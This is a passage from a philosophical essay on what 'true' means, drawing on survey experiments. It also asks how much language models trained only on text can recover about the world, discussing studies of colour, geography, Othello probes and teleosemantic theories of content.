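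A child who keeps track of who calls things by their right names is responding to a connection between words and things. She then relies on this connection where she can't check it, much as Field relied on his friend's report of snow in Alabama. Tracking reliability in this way may not require a concept of truth, since vervet monkeys also pay less attention to a monkey that has repeatedly given misleading alarm calls. But it shows that children learning whom to agree with are learning more than which words people say in reply to other words.

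### Asking people what truth is

In the 1930s the Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss interviewed about 300 people without philosophical training, asking questions like what all true things have in common. Their answers varied widely, and he concluded that ordinary people have many notions of truth, none of them dominant. Reuter and Brun (2022), in *Empirical Studies on Truth and the Project of Re-engineering Truth*, admire Næss as a pioneer but distrust his method. People can use a concept easily and still describe it badly, just as English speakers use "the" correctly but can't state the rule for it. His interviews may therefore show that people have many theories of truth, but not that they use the word in many ways. A follower of Wittgenstein should welcome this criticism, since it implies that we should look at what people do with the word.

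Reuter and Brun report a study in which Barnard and Ulatowski had some participants read about Anna, who calculates that 30 + 55 = 85, and others about Bruno, who has painted his house the colour of a clear summer sky and claims that it is blue. Everyone then rated the statement "If a claim reports how the world is, then it is true" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.63 after the story about the house and 2.81 after the one about arithmetic. So people seem to find talk of correspondence more natural for houses than for sums, and philosophers also find it easiest to defend for things like houses. But deflationists can agree with the statement too, since they also call Bruno's claim true if his house is blue.

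The philosopher Max Kölbel gave his students a questionnaire about Ali G, a comic character. Many counted "Ali G is funny" as true or false, but also counted as true the claim that statements about what is funny can't be true or false. Kölbel suggests that they used "true" in a deflationary sense for the first and a more substantial sense for the second. He published no figures, and the students may just have contradicted themselves.

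### The stolen Rolex

Reuter and Brun instead gave people short stories and asked whether a character's answer was true. In one, Maria tells a friend that she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner in her safe. She bought it a few years ago and put it there, but a burglar has stolen it without her knowing. In the other, Robert is on his way to a party and says that Jill is there, because she told him a few hours earlier that she would go, but she has changed her plans and isn't there.

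Most philosophers would expect nearly everyone to call these answers false. Of the 91 people whose replies Reuter and Brun analysed, 56.8% called Maria's answer true, and 59.6% called Robert's true. They then repeated the study with 100 new people and put the claim into the question, asking for example whether Robert's answer that Jill was at the party was true or false. In the party story 23 out of 50 people still said "true", and in the Rolex story 32 out of 50 did.

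Reuter and Brun also reversed the stories, so that the speaker forgets something and happens to be right. Robert has forgotten that Jill told him she wasn't going to the party, says that she is there, and finds her there. His answer was called true by 65.2% of participants. Maria has forgotten that she bought the watch and says that it isn't in her safe, which is correct because the burglar took it. Only 35.4% called her answer true, and 54.2% called it false. These results don't fit a theory on which people check statements only against the facts, or one on which they check them only against the speaker's other beliefs. Reuter and Brun conclude that "true" is ambiguous, with one sense for each kind of check.

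Some people may have been answering an easier question, such as whether Maria was honest. Reuter and Brun tested this with 137 people and the original Rolex story. When they asked only whether Maria's answer was true, 71.1% said that it was. When they first asked whether she had answered to the best of her knowledge, which let people credit her with honesty, 51.1% said that her answer was true. In a third group, 44.7% said that her answer was "correct". The drop from 71.1% to 51.1% was only marginally significant, but it suggests that honesty accounts for some of the "true" answers and not all of them. Several people explained that the answer was true "based on the information she had at the time".

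This explanation doesn't fit the coherence theory of truth very well either. On most versions of that theory, a statement is true if it fits into a large body of beliefs, and people now know about the burglary. The participants considered only whether Maria's answer fitted what she had reason to believe when she spoke.

### Six ways of asking

Ricciardi and Reuter, in *Truth and Perspective*, suspected that the wording of the question made a difference. Each participant read one of two stories and answered one of six questions about it. One story was about a party. In the other, George asks Sally where Joe is, and she answers, "Joe is in Boston", because Joe told her the night before that he had a job interview there. But the company has cancelled the interview, and Joe is still in Berkeley.

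Ricciardi and Reuter recruited 481 people and left out 46 who failed a check on their attention or their understanding of the story. The remaining 435 all knew that Joe was not in Boston (or that the guest was not at the party) and agreed that the speaker's answer was justified by what she knew. The results below combine both stories:

| Question, as worded for Sally's story | "Yes" |
|---|---|
| Did Sally speak in a true way about the subject matter? | 90.5% |
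| Has Sally said the truth? | 73.9% |
| Is Sally's answer true? | 40.6% |
| Is it true what Sally said? | 40.3% |
| Is the statement enclosed within quotation marks true? | 16.9% |
| Is it true that Joe is in Boston? | 3.0% |

People said "yes" less often as the questions moved from what Sally did to what she claimed. Of those who said "yes", 76% reported taking the speaker's perspective, compared with 16% of those who said "no". Those who said "yes" also rated whether she was honest as more important, at an average of 3.65 out of 5, compared with 2.81 among those who said "no".

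Ricciardi and Reuter consider four explanations:

- "True" has two meanings. It can mean that a claim fits the facts or that it fits what the speaker had reason to believe, and mentioning the speaker makes some people think of the second.
- "True" has one meaning, but it always involves somebody's point of view, as "tasty" arguably involves somebody's taste. People normally use their own point of view, and a question about Sally leads some of them to use hers.
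- "True" just means that a claim fits the facts, but some people silently add "given what she knew", perhaps because they don't want to accuse an honest person of saying something false.
- Some people confuse "true" with "truthful" without noticing.

They don't think there is enough evidence yet to choose between these explanations. The wording of the questions gives some support to the last one. The first five questions still make sense if "true" is replaced with "honest", or "truth" with a similar word, but nobody would ask whether it is honest that Joe is in Boston. However, many people also called Maria's answer "correct", and "correct" has no counterpart like "truthful" that they could have confused it with. The third explanation seems to need the fewest assumptions, since the people who defended Maria's answer often added the missing words themselves.

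The wording also matters for theories of reference. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument about Luke assumes that his claim about Peano is false. But when Machery and colleagues tested a similar case in four countries in 2009, between 33% and 44% of people called the claim true. In their story, a speaker called Ivy says that Tsu Ch'ung Chih was a great astronomer, not knowing that people wrongly credit him with somebody else's discovery. The "true" answers seemed to support the description theory of names that Kripke rejected. Ricciardi and Reuter think that these people probably took Ivy's point of view. When Devitt and Porot ran a version in 2018 that didn't mention a speaker, 95% of people said "false", as Kripke's account predicts.

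### What a deflationist would expect

Ricciardi and Reuter take the last row of the table as a sign that people understand "Is it true that Joe is in Boston?" as the correspondence theory says they should. A deflationist would have predicted the same result for a simpler reason, because on that view asking whether it is true that Joe is in Boston is just asking whether Joe is in Boston. Ricciardi and Reuter had already excluded everyone who got the latter question wrong, so it would have been strange if many of the others had said "yes" to the former. A coherence theorist could also expect this result, because the question doesn't mention Sally and people would answer it from their own beliefs.

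The same applies to the coin studies. If the frog says that the coin is in the white box and the frog is mistaken, it isn't true that the coin is in the white box. By Horwich's schema, the coin isn't in the white box, so it must be in the other one. For the elephant, the child has to take the same kind of step twice. Mascaro and Morin accept that richer and leaner theories of truth can agree that children have learned an operation that takes them from "'p' is not true" to "not p". They describe this operation as evaluating the relation between a representation and what it represents. A deflationist would accept the operation without that description, and the children's answers would be the same.

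The divided answers about Sally are a problem for both theories. "What Sally said is true" and "Sally said that Joe is in Boston" should together imply that Joe is in Boston. Two-fifths of the people who judged what Sally said called it true while knowing that Joe was somewhere else. If they were using "true" in its ordinary sense, they didn't accept the inference that, according to Horwich, gives us a reason to have the word. Both sides can say that these people were answering a slightly different question, and the evidence about perspective makes this plausible. But deflationists need this reply more. The correspondence theory is an account of what truth is, and people could use the word loosely even if that account is correct. According to minimalism, accepting the schema explains everything people do with "true", so minimalists have to explain the loose uses as well.

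Apart from such cases, the same statements count as true under both theories. The theories differ on whether those statements have anything else in common, and asking people to sort statements into true and false is unlikely to settle that.

### "Water" and "true"

The philosophical part of the objection was that a word's meaning is the use people learn to make of it. But if Putnam is right about Twin Earth, people could learn "water", and refer to H₂O with it, before anyone knew any chemistry. How someone learns a concept is different from what the concept refers to. Similarly, a child might learn "true" entirely by agreeing with people and correcting them, and the word might still refer to a relation between statements and the world that she has never thought about.

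A Wittgensteinian can answer that "water" is a special case, because the way we use it leaves room for this kind of discovery. We learn it from samples and treat it as the name of whatever those samples are. If the clear liquid in a glass turns out to be vinegar, we stop calling it water, and we let chemists overrule us. Our use of "true" doesn't seem to leave room for a similar discovery. Nobody would agree that Bob is asleep but take back "It's true that Bob is asleep" because a philosopher found that the statement lacked the right relation to the world.

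This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that "water" proves the correspondence theory. The example shows only that learning need not settle what a word picks out, and correspondence theorists still have to give a reason to believe in the further relation. They might point to the children who chose the more accurate informant. The children's strategy works because an informant who calls a ball a "ball" is a good guide to the names of other things, and we have to mention the connection between her words and the things she names to explain why. A deflationist can accept this explanation but say that it is about the informant and her words and doesn't need a theory of truth.

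The disagreement is then about words like "ball" rather than "true", and the objection from learning is much weaker there. Even if nobody teaches children to compare whole sentences with facts, parents do teach them which things to call balls, usually with a ball in sight. A child who corrects someone for calling a cat a dog has to know which animals those words are for, whether or not she has learned to say that a statement isn't true.

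## How much of the world can be recovered from text

A language model trained only on text learns the word "ball" without ever seeing a ball. But it receives far more sentences than any child hears, and most of them were written by people who learned words like "ball" by encountering the things themselves. The question is how much of the connection between words and things a learner could work out from the sentences alone. According to a well-known argument, even a complete list of true sentences would not settle what any single name refers to.

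### Swapping Ann and Bob

In the small language with the names "Ann" and "Bob", exchanging what the two names denote turned the true sentence "Ann loves Bob" into a false one. Hilary Putnam showed that we can undo the damage by changing the predicates as well. Call Bob Ann's opposite and Ann Bob's opposite, and replace the old list of what the words denote with this one:

- "Ann" denotes Bob, and "Bob" denotes Ann.
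- "Sleeps" applies to a thing if and only if that thing's opposite sleeps.
- "Loves" applies to two things, taken in order, if and only if the first one's opposite loves the second one's opposite.

As before, Bob is asleep, Ann is awake, and Ann loves Bob but he does not love her. On the new list, "Bob sleeps" is about Ann. It is still true, because "sleeps" now applies to anyone whose opposite is asleep, and Ann's opposite is Bob. In "Ann loves Bob", the names now denote Bob and Ann, in that order, and "loves" applies to them if Bob's opposite loves Ann's opposite. The sentence is still true, because Bob's opposite is Ann, Ann's opposite is Bob, and Ann loves Bob. "Bob loves Ann" is still false, because it is now true only if Bob loves Ann, and he does not.

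Longer sentences also keep their truth values, since the truth value of a sentence built with "not" or "and" depends only on the truth values of its parts. The two lists give every sentence the same truth value in every possible situation, although they assign a different object to each name. If Bob woke up, for example, "Bob sleeps" would become false on both lists.

However many things there are, we can change which of them our words apply to without changing a sentence's truth value, as long as we match the things one to one. Putnam, for example, reinterprets "A cat is on a mat" so that "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to trees, and the sentence keeps its truth value.

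A body of text contains much less than the truth value of every sentence in every possible situation. If truth values alone fixed reference, nothing would fix it, either for people's words or for a model's. Putnam used this argument against the idea that our words correspond to a mind-independent world. Most of his critics concluded instead that something besides the truth of sentences helps fix reference.

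Causation is one candidate for what fixes reference. People's uses of "Ann" trace back causally to Ann, not to Bob. Putnam answered that a causal theory of reference is only more theory, so we can reinterpret its word "causes" along with every other word. But David Lewis pointed out in *Putnam's Paradox* that on a causal theory, the causes themselves fix reference, not our accepting a sentence about causes. They would do so even if nobody had a theory of causation.

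Lewis preferred another reply. He thought some properties are more natural than others, in the sense that they mark real similarities between things. Two sleeping people are alike in a way that two people whose opposites are asleep need not be. If two interpretations fit the sentences equally well, he held, the correct one assigns the more natural properties to the predicates.

These replies have different consequences for a language model. If causes rule out the swap, they do so through the text's origin, which a learner can't discover by studying the text. If naturalness rules it out, the sentences and the world might together be enough. But Lewis's reply assumes that there is already something to interpret, since even the ants' meaningless tracks would have a most natural interpretation.

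The swap also has to reinterpret both the names and the predicates. If "sleeps" still applies to sleepers, and "Bob sleeps" is true while "Ann sleeps" is false, then "Bob" has to denote the one who is asleep. A learner who somehow knew what a few predicates apply to could work out a lot about what the names denote.

### What assertions give away

Even without learning what expressions refer to, a learner might discover which of them have the same value. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) proved when this is possible. They were responding to Bender and Koller's example of a model that only reads code, and they concentrated on assertions, such as a line stating that x equals 3. Programmers tend to write assertions that hold, so these lines are evidence of which expressions have the same value. The English sentence "This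 cat is the cat that Mary owns" similarly equates two expressions. Merrill and his colleagues therefore imagine a learner that can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context, and that always gets a correct answer.

If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic, the learner can succeed. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and labels each expression with the position of the first string that has the same value. If the list starts with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, then "4", "2+2" and "1+3" all get the label "fifth". The learner can then tell exactly which expressions are equal. But it labels four "fifth", and any other set of distinct labels would have worked as well, because a permutation leaves the pattern of equalities unchanged.

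Learning is harder if an expression's value can change with its context, as the value of "it" does. Suppose a programming language uses M for a secret number, which might be infinite, and the learner wants to know whether "n < M" always has the same value as "True". It asks about n = 3, n = 10 and n = 1000, and the answer is yes each time. M could be infinite, or it could be 1001, in which case the two expressions have different values from n = 1001 onwards. The same doubt remains after any finite number of questions. Merrill and colleagues conclude that no learner can master every language of this kind from assertions.

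This resembles Kripke's sceptical argument about "plus", with M in place of 57. Somebody who watched the programs run would also see only finitely many results, so the proof doesn't show that text is worse than other evidence. The proof also counts a single mistake as failure, a standard no human speaker meets. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect these to be harder.

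Some experimental evidence supports this. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) reports that models trained on an artificial logical language were substantially worse at capturing meaning when the values of expressions depended on context and everything else stayed the same.

### Cats and redundancy

One sentence *entails* another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that one can infer entailments from the frequencies of sentences, given some assumptions about speakers.

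In their simplest case, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. John has either one cat or two, with equal probability, and the language has only two sentences, "John has a cat" and "John has at least two cats". A speaker who knows how many cats there are picks a true sentence at random, and then picks again, perhaps choosing the same one. The possible texts have these probabilities:

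- "At least two cats", then "a cat": 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8
- "At least two cats", twice: 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8
- "A cat", then "at least two cats": 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8
- "A cat", twice: 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/8

After saying "John has at least two cats", the speaker is just as likely to say "John has a cat" as to repeat the original sentence, because John has a cat whenever he has at least two. After saying "John has a cat", the speaker is much less likely to say "John has at least two cats" than to repeat the original sentence, since John may have only one. So someone who knew these frequencies, but nothing about cats, could discover that "John has at least two cats" entails "John has a cat" and not the other way round.

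Real speakers don't choose true sentences at random, so Merrill and colleagues proved a similar result for speakers who try to be informative and brief, as Paul Grice thought people do. But the amount of text required is a problem. They estimate that counting sentences would reveal entailments between four-word sentences in a collection about the size of the training text for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. Ten-word sentences would require about ten million such collections. A language model might do better than counting, because it also assigns probabilities to sentences it has never seen.

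In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. The models' probabilities revealed entailments between ordinary English sentences well above chance, though not perfectly. The theory assumes that speakers avoid saying what they have already implied, so it predicts that an entailed sentence will be an unlikely continuation, but in most of the tests it was a likely one.

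This seems to be because people repeat themselves more than Grice's ideal speaker would. In six collections of text, from Wikipedia to restaurant reviews, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five before them, which is far more than the theory allows. Merrill and colleagues suggest that people often repeat themselves when they explain something. The models' probabilities still carry information about which sentences follow from which, and they were more informative in models that predicted text better.

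This is evidence that models can learn part of the inferential role that conceptual role theorists care about. But Putnam's swap leaves entailments unchanged, so we can't tell from them which of the two people "Ann" denotes. To find out whether text also contains information about what words stand for, researchers have compared the structure inside models with the structure of particular things in the world, starting with colours.

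### The arrangement of colours

People see orange as closer to red than to blue. Colour scientists have used judgements like this to build a three-dimensional space called CIELAB, in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) asked whether colour words have a similar arrangement in language models trained only on text.

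They used an existing survey in which 51 people had named 330 colour samples, and took the 18 most common colour words. For each word, they calculated the average position in CIELAB of the samples given that name, and extracted the word's vector from BERT and two similar models. Then they compared the two arrangements by ranking all pairs of words by similarity, once using a model's vectors and once using the CIELAB positions, which approximate human vision.

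The agreement between the rankings was modest. A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 none. The highest score for any layer of any model was 0.33, so the rankings agreed about two-thirds of the time and disagreed about a third. With the words placed in simple sentences like "the skirt is red", BERT's layers averaged 0.19. When the researchers shuffled the colours, so that "red" might go with the position of green, the scores were no longer distinguishable from zero.

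A table counting which words occur within three words of each colour word scored 0.17, so some of the arrangement of colours can be recovered from nearby words without a neural network. *From task structures to world models* (2023) calls the match in such studies "often underwhelming", which is fair for these older models, though it anticipated that larger ones would do better.

Abdou and colleagues also fitted a formula that converts a model's vectors into CIELAB positions. This worked much better. After they subtracted what the same method achieved with shuffled colours, the formula accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in colour. But they fitted it using the correct positions of most of the colours, so it only had to predict the rest. The first method shows how much of the arrangement is already in the model's vectors, while the second shows how much someone could recover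 from those vectors if they already knew where some of the colours belong.

### Turning the compass

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, had the models do the converting themselves. They wrote out small grids of zeros containing a single 1, and labelled each grid with a word for the position of the 1, such as "northeast" for the top right corner. After showing a model some labelled grids for words like "north" and "east", they tested it on words they had left out, such as "south" and "west". They did the same with colours, using the numerical codes that computers use. They showed the model basic colours and shades of red, then asked it to name shades of blue.

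The models might have seen such grids and codes during training. To control for this, Patel and Pavlick also turned the compass, so that "north" consistently went with what is really east, "east" with south, and so on. They rotated the colours in a similar way. In a third version, they scrambled the labels at random. Here is how often GPT-3 gave the right word:

| | Original | Turned | Scrambled | Guessing among the right kind of words |
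|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words like "left" and "top" | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

Four smaller models did little or no better than guessing on directions. The scores for colours are somewhat generous, because Patel and Pavlick accepted "red" when the right answer was "deep tuscan red". According to *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the results suggest that GPT-3's colour terms have nearly the same structure as the colour codes. That seems too strong for a model that was right less than a quarter of the time. Still, GPT-3 did well only when the labels preserved the relations between words that it had learned from text, so it was clearly using those relations.

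Patel and Pavlick compared the original and turned versions to rule out memorisation, but the comparison also illustrates Putnam's point. GPT-3 used "north" to mean east about as well as it used "north" to mean north. The relations it had learned between the directions fitted both uses, and the examples in the prompt determined which one applied. If we know only that north is opposite south and that east is a quarter-turn clockwise from north, we can't tell which way north is, but one correct example is enough to tell us.

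Besides these relations, ordinary text contains sentences such as "The sun rises in the east" and "Penguins live in the far south." But a learner can use these sentences to find east only if it can pick out the sun.

### A map of the world in Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark made the best-known attempt to find a map inside a language model. They ran the names of almost 40,000 places, from Los Angeles to the Caspian Sea, through Llama 2 and recorded the network's internal activity at the end of each name. They trained a probe on some of the places to estimate latitude and longitude as weighted sums of the recorded values, then tested it on the rest.

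They measured the results by R², which is 1 if the estimates are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average. For the largest version of Llama 2, R² was 0.91 for places around the world and 0.86 for places in the United States, but only 0.36 for places in New York City, many of them obscure. The same method recovered the death dates of historical figures with an R² of 0.84 and the release dates of songs, films and books with an R² of 0.89.

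Some of this map's geometry may come from the probe rather than the model. If the network represented only which country each place was in, the probe could still produce a passable world map by learning from its training examples to put each place in the middle of its country. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained new probes without any places from one country, then tested them on places in that country.

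For each place, Gurnee and Tegmark measured the error as the percentage of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Random estimates would give 50%. For the largest model, the error was about 7% when the probe was trained on other places in the same country, and about 16% when it was not. The probes tended to put a country left out of training in the right direction from the others but at the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has learned a layout of its own, and that the probe memorises how to convert it into our coordinates. If so, the model's map is like an atlas page without a scale or grid, which a reader can line up with the Earth after identifying a few cities.

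Simpler statistics also contain some of this layout. Gatti et al. (2022) point out in *Spatial representations without spatial computations* that some properties of geographical maps can be retrieved from counts of how often words occur together. People write about Lyon and Grenoble in the same sentence partly because the cities are close together.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) supports the general finding. It returned to Gurnee and Tegmark's places and release dates with a more flexible probe, which looks for curves and surfaces inside the network instead of assuming that a date corresponds to a position along a straight line. The paper reports finding them for both time and space in the smallest Llama 2.

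In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used commercial systems from OpenAI, Google and others that convert a whole text into one vector, and trained no probe. To order American presidents' State of the Union addresses by date, they subtracted the vectors of some early speeches from those of some late ones and treated the difference as the direction of time. They then ranked the other speeches by how closely their vectors pointed in that direction. They report that this gave a rather accurate ordering, and that a similar method worked for places.

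This method gives the models much less help than a probe with thousands of adjustable weights. But speeches contain many clues to their date, such as wars and the names of politicians, so it is not surprising that systems which summarise their content also preserve their chronological order. The researchers still had to say which speeches were early and which were late, because the same line could otherwise have run backwards.

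### Changing the board

A probe can find information that a network never uses. The clearest evidence that a network uses an internal map comes from Othello, a board game in which players take turns placing discs on 64 squares and turning over their opponent's discs. In a 2023 experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves, with no information about the board or the rules. The network learned to continue the lists with legal moves, and probes could read the state of the board from its internal activity.

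The researchers also changed the network's internal activity so that a probe would read a different disc on one of the squares. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even though the list of moves it had received had not changed. Its moves therefore depended on the internal board, just as BERT's verbs depended on its internal record of singular and plural.

Later work made the internal board look less orderly. According to two 2024 studies reported by Millière and Buckner, the network relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules that together usually give the right answer. There is also no evidence that it uses its board to look several moves ahead. This weakens the claim that the network has understood the game as a whole. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the network keeps track of the discs, since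 a person may also keep track of something using rough rules.

Othello is a favourable case because almost everything that matters about the game is in the list of moves. We could play the same game with 64 people in a field who sit down and stand up, and the list wouldn't change. Nothing in the network's training would make its internal board represent wooden squares rather than those people. Perhaps this doesn't matter for Othello, where we care only about the structure of the game, but it matters for Paris, because a city with the same position in a similar network of roads, rivers and capitals would still be a different city.

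### Matching whole systems

If two systems have the same structure, we may be able to line them up without any examples of matching parts. The more irregular the structure, the better this should work. The coastline of Norway fits onto a copy of itself in only one way, while a circle of evenly spaced points fits onto a copy in many ways because it can be rotated.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* describes work by Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard, who compared 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images. A linear conversion turned the vectors of one kind of model into those of the other fairly accurately. But the researchers found this conversion using pictures they had already paired with words.

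In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a translator between the vectors of different text models without paired examples, so it never saw the same text in both systems. Its translations often came close to the right vector. This shows that models can share a great deal of structure even if different companies build them. But both sides of the translation came from text, so the result is better evidence about text models than about the world.

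Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers went further in the same year by matching text models with image models without any paired examples of words and pictures. They compared the distances between words in a text model with the distances between groups of pictures in an image model, and looked for the assignment of words to groups that made the two sets of distances agree best. For many small sets of categories, this method found the right assignment. In those cases, the distances were enough to tell which pictures were of cats and which were of lorries.

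This is compatible with Putnam's argument, which implies that one can always find another assignment that fits equally well. His swap changed the predicates along with the names, which the matching experiments don't allow. The researchers assume that closeness between words should correspond to visual similarity between pictures, as computed by a particular kind of network, and not to an artificial relation invented to match cats with lorries. This is close to Lewis's restriction to natural properties, except that the researchers chose the relation themselves. With the relation fixed, most of the deviant assignments no longer fit.

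### Flowers and bananas

Text also captures some aspects of the world better than others. Qihui Xu and colleagues compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with those of several large language models in their 2025 paper *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*. The ratings covered features such as how pleasant a word's meaning is, how strongly people experience it by sight or smell, and how much it involves actions of the hand or foot. The models agreed with people most on features that have little to do with the senses, less on sensory features, and least on features involving action. Models also trained on images agreed more closely with people on visual features.

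This is what one would expect if people seldom write down what they all know from using their bodies. Many texts mention that roses smell sweet, but few describe how one's fingers move to avoid the thorns. The results suggest that adding pictures fills one gap and leaves others. Text may still contain the missing information, since ratings are a crude measure and later models may do better.

It is less clear what such gaps mean for reference. People blind from birth can't have learned what "red" refers to by seeing red things, but nobody doubts they can talk about red. John Locke and other empiricist philosophers thought such people could learn at most isolated facts about colour. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Judy Kim and colleagues found nearly the opposite.

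Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups reasoned about colour in similar ways. They thought that two bananas are more likely to share a colour than two cars, and so are two stop signs, because a stop sign's colour has a purpose. They also made similar inferences about invented objects and gave similar explanations. The blind participants seem to have learned from conversation what colours depend on better than they learned which things have which colours.

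A large language model probably differs from people born blind in this respect, because its training text mentions yellow bananas many times. Otherwise the comparison gives some support to the view that the model refers to colours, since it shows that a person can refer to colours and reason well about them without ever having had the experiences that sighted people associate with colour words. A gap in a model's sensory knowledge therefore doesn't by itself show that its word "red" fails to refer.

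But blind people have other connections with coloured things. They can hold a banana, ask somebody what colour it is, and choose a red shirt because a friend said it suits them. They also know from their other senses what it is to perceive something. The study doesn't show that someone connected to the world only through text could refer to colours, because none of its participants were in that position.

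### The novelist's island

The experiments show that text contains a good deal of information about how things in the world are arranged, and that models pick up some of it. This makes it harder to accept Bender and Koller's claim that nobody could learn from form alone how words relate to things. If we hold a few natural relations fixed, or identify a few words by example, the structure of text can leave very few ways of matching the rest with things. But a learner that had only text would still need something to supply that first connection between words and things.

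Even a perfect match would not be enough for reference. Suppose a novelist invents an island and draws a map of its coast, hills and five villages. By coincidence, the map fits a real island that she has never heard of. A sailor could use her map to find the harbour. But her names don't refer to the real villages, and if she writes that the northern village burned down, she hasn't said anything false about the real one.

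Llama 2's map of France is different because it matches France for a reason. People who lived or travelled there wrote about the country, and the network learned from what they wrote. But a barometer's reading also matches the weather for a reason, and a barometer doesn't refer to the weather. Whether a model refers to a place would have to depend on something about how it acquired its map or how it uses it.

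## Whether a model's states are about the world or only about its inputs

Llama 2 formed its internal map of France from text that people had written about the country. According to a simple argument, the map can therefore only be about text:

1. A language model receives only signals, in the form of numbers for tokens, and it sends out only signals.
2. So everything that shapes its internal states, in training or in use, is a signal.
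3. So those states are about signals and not about anything beyond them.

We can call this the *channel argument*. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) treats a similar worry as the main challenge to the claim that models represent the world. The worry is that if models are limited to text, their states may have only shallow, linguistic contents.

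The argument applies just as well to a brain. Light stops at the retina, and only nerve impulses continue to the brain. The brain's output is also impulses, many of which go to muscles. By the same three steps, your thoughts about Paris would be about nerve impulses. But people thought about Paris for centuries before anyone knew what nerves do. Someone who knows her cousin only from letters has beliefs about her cousin, not about ink. Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2, because we can learn about a thing from signals it causes.

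This doesn't show that models are like brains. A sceptic can give up the channel argument and look for a difference between the two. For example, pretraining corrects a model only by comparing its predictions with more text, whereas a person who misjudges a step can learn from falling.

### The brain in the vat

In the essay that begins with the ant, Putnam imagines a brain that has always lived in a vat. A computer sends it the impulses that a body would have sent, so the brain seems to see trees and walk among them. Nobody designed the computer, so the brain has no connection to real trees through a designer either. Putnam asks what the brain's word "tree" refers to.

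If a computer produces all the experiences of a brain in a vat, Putnam thinks the brain's word "tree" can't refer to trees, since nothing connects the word with them. It might refer to the tree-like things in the brain's experience, to the electronic impulses that cause those experiences, or to a part of the computer's program. The brain may then be right when it thinks "There is a tree in front of me". It would be wrong if it thought "I am a brain in a vat", because its word "vat" would refer to something in its experience or the program, and the brain isn't inside that thing.

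The vat brain could receive exactly the same impulses as yours, yet your word "tree" refers to trees and its word doesn't. So what a word refers to depends partly on where the signals come from. The vat brain's signals come from a program that has nothing to do with trees, whereas a language model's come mostly from people, many of whom had seen trees.

Putnam considered a machine that chats well enough to pass for a person but has no sense organs, and denied that its word "apple" refers to apples. Its programmers had seen apples, but he thought this connection was too weak, partly because the machine would carry on chatting about apples if all apples disappeared. A language model without tools would do the same once its training was over. However, its words depend on what millions of people wrote in a world with apples, not just on what a few programmers knew. That is a stronger connection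 than Putnam considered, but we need a theory of content to tell whether it is strong enough for the model's words to refer to apples.

### Flies and bees

When a fly passes in front of a frog, the frog's nervous system enters a state that makes its tongue shoot out. The fly caused this state, but so did the light reflected from the fly, the dark spot on the frog's retina and the impulses in its optic nerve. The state has *proximal* content if it is about the spot or the impulses, and *distal* content if it is about the fly. The channel argument implies that a model's states can have only proximal content.

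Bees sometimes cause the same state in a frog that flies do. If a state is about whatever causes it, this one is about flies-or-bees, and a frog that snaps at a bee hasn't made a mistake. On this view, no state could be mistaken, because anything that caused it would be part of what it was about. Millière and Buckner distinguish a representation from a mere effect by its capacity for error.

Many philosophers try to explain error by appealing to function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because hearts exist today as a result of past hearts pumping blood. Similarly, the frog's ancestors survived because this state sent their tongues towards flies, and they were fed by the flies rather than by spots on their retinas. So the state is supposed to occur when there is a fly, and it misrepresents a bee as a fly. *Teleosemantics* is the view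 that a state is about what evolution or training selected it to track.

On this view, a state represents something if it meets three conditions:

- It carries information about the thing, because it reliably varies with it.
- The system uses that information to guide what it does.
- Evolution or learning kept the state because it carried that information.

None of these conditions requires the state to be right most of the time. *The Vector Grounding Problem* gives the example of an animal that detects predators. A false alarm does the animal little harm, while a missed predator may kill it, so it may do best with a detector that goes off at almost any noise. Most of its alarms would then be false, but they would still be about predators.

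Function doesn't settle every question about content. The flies that fed the frog's ancestors were also small dark moving things, so it isn't clear from the frog's evolutionary history whether its state is about flies or about small dark moving things. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière consider such worries misguided if we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. This may be reasonable for the frog, since little depends on the answer. But the answer matters when the same kind of question is whether a model's state is about Paris or about what texts say about Paris.

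### Looking for a mistake inside a network

Researchers can test some of these conditions directly. Millière and Buckner describe how one could do this for grammatical number, the difference between a singular and a plural subject:

1. Train a probe to read the subject's number from the model's internal activity, then try it on new sentences. If it succeeds, the activity carries the information.
2. Erase this information, as Lasri and colleagues did with BERT, and leave the rest of the activity alone. If the model's verbs stop agreeing with their subjects, the model was using it.
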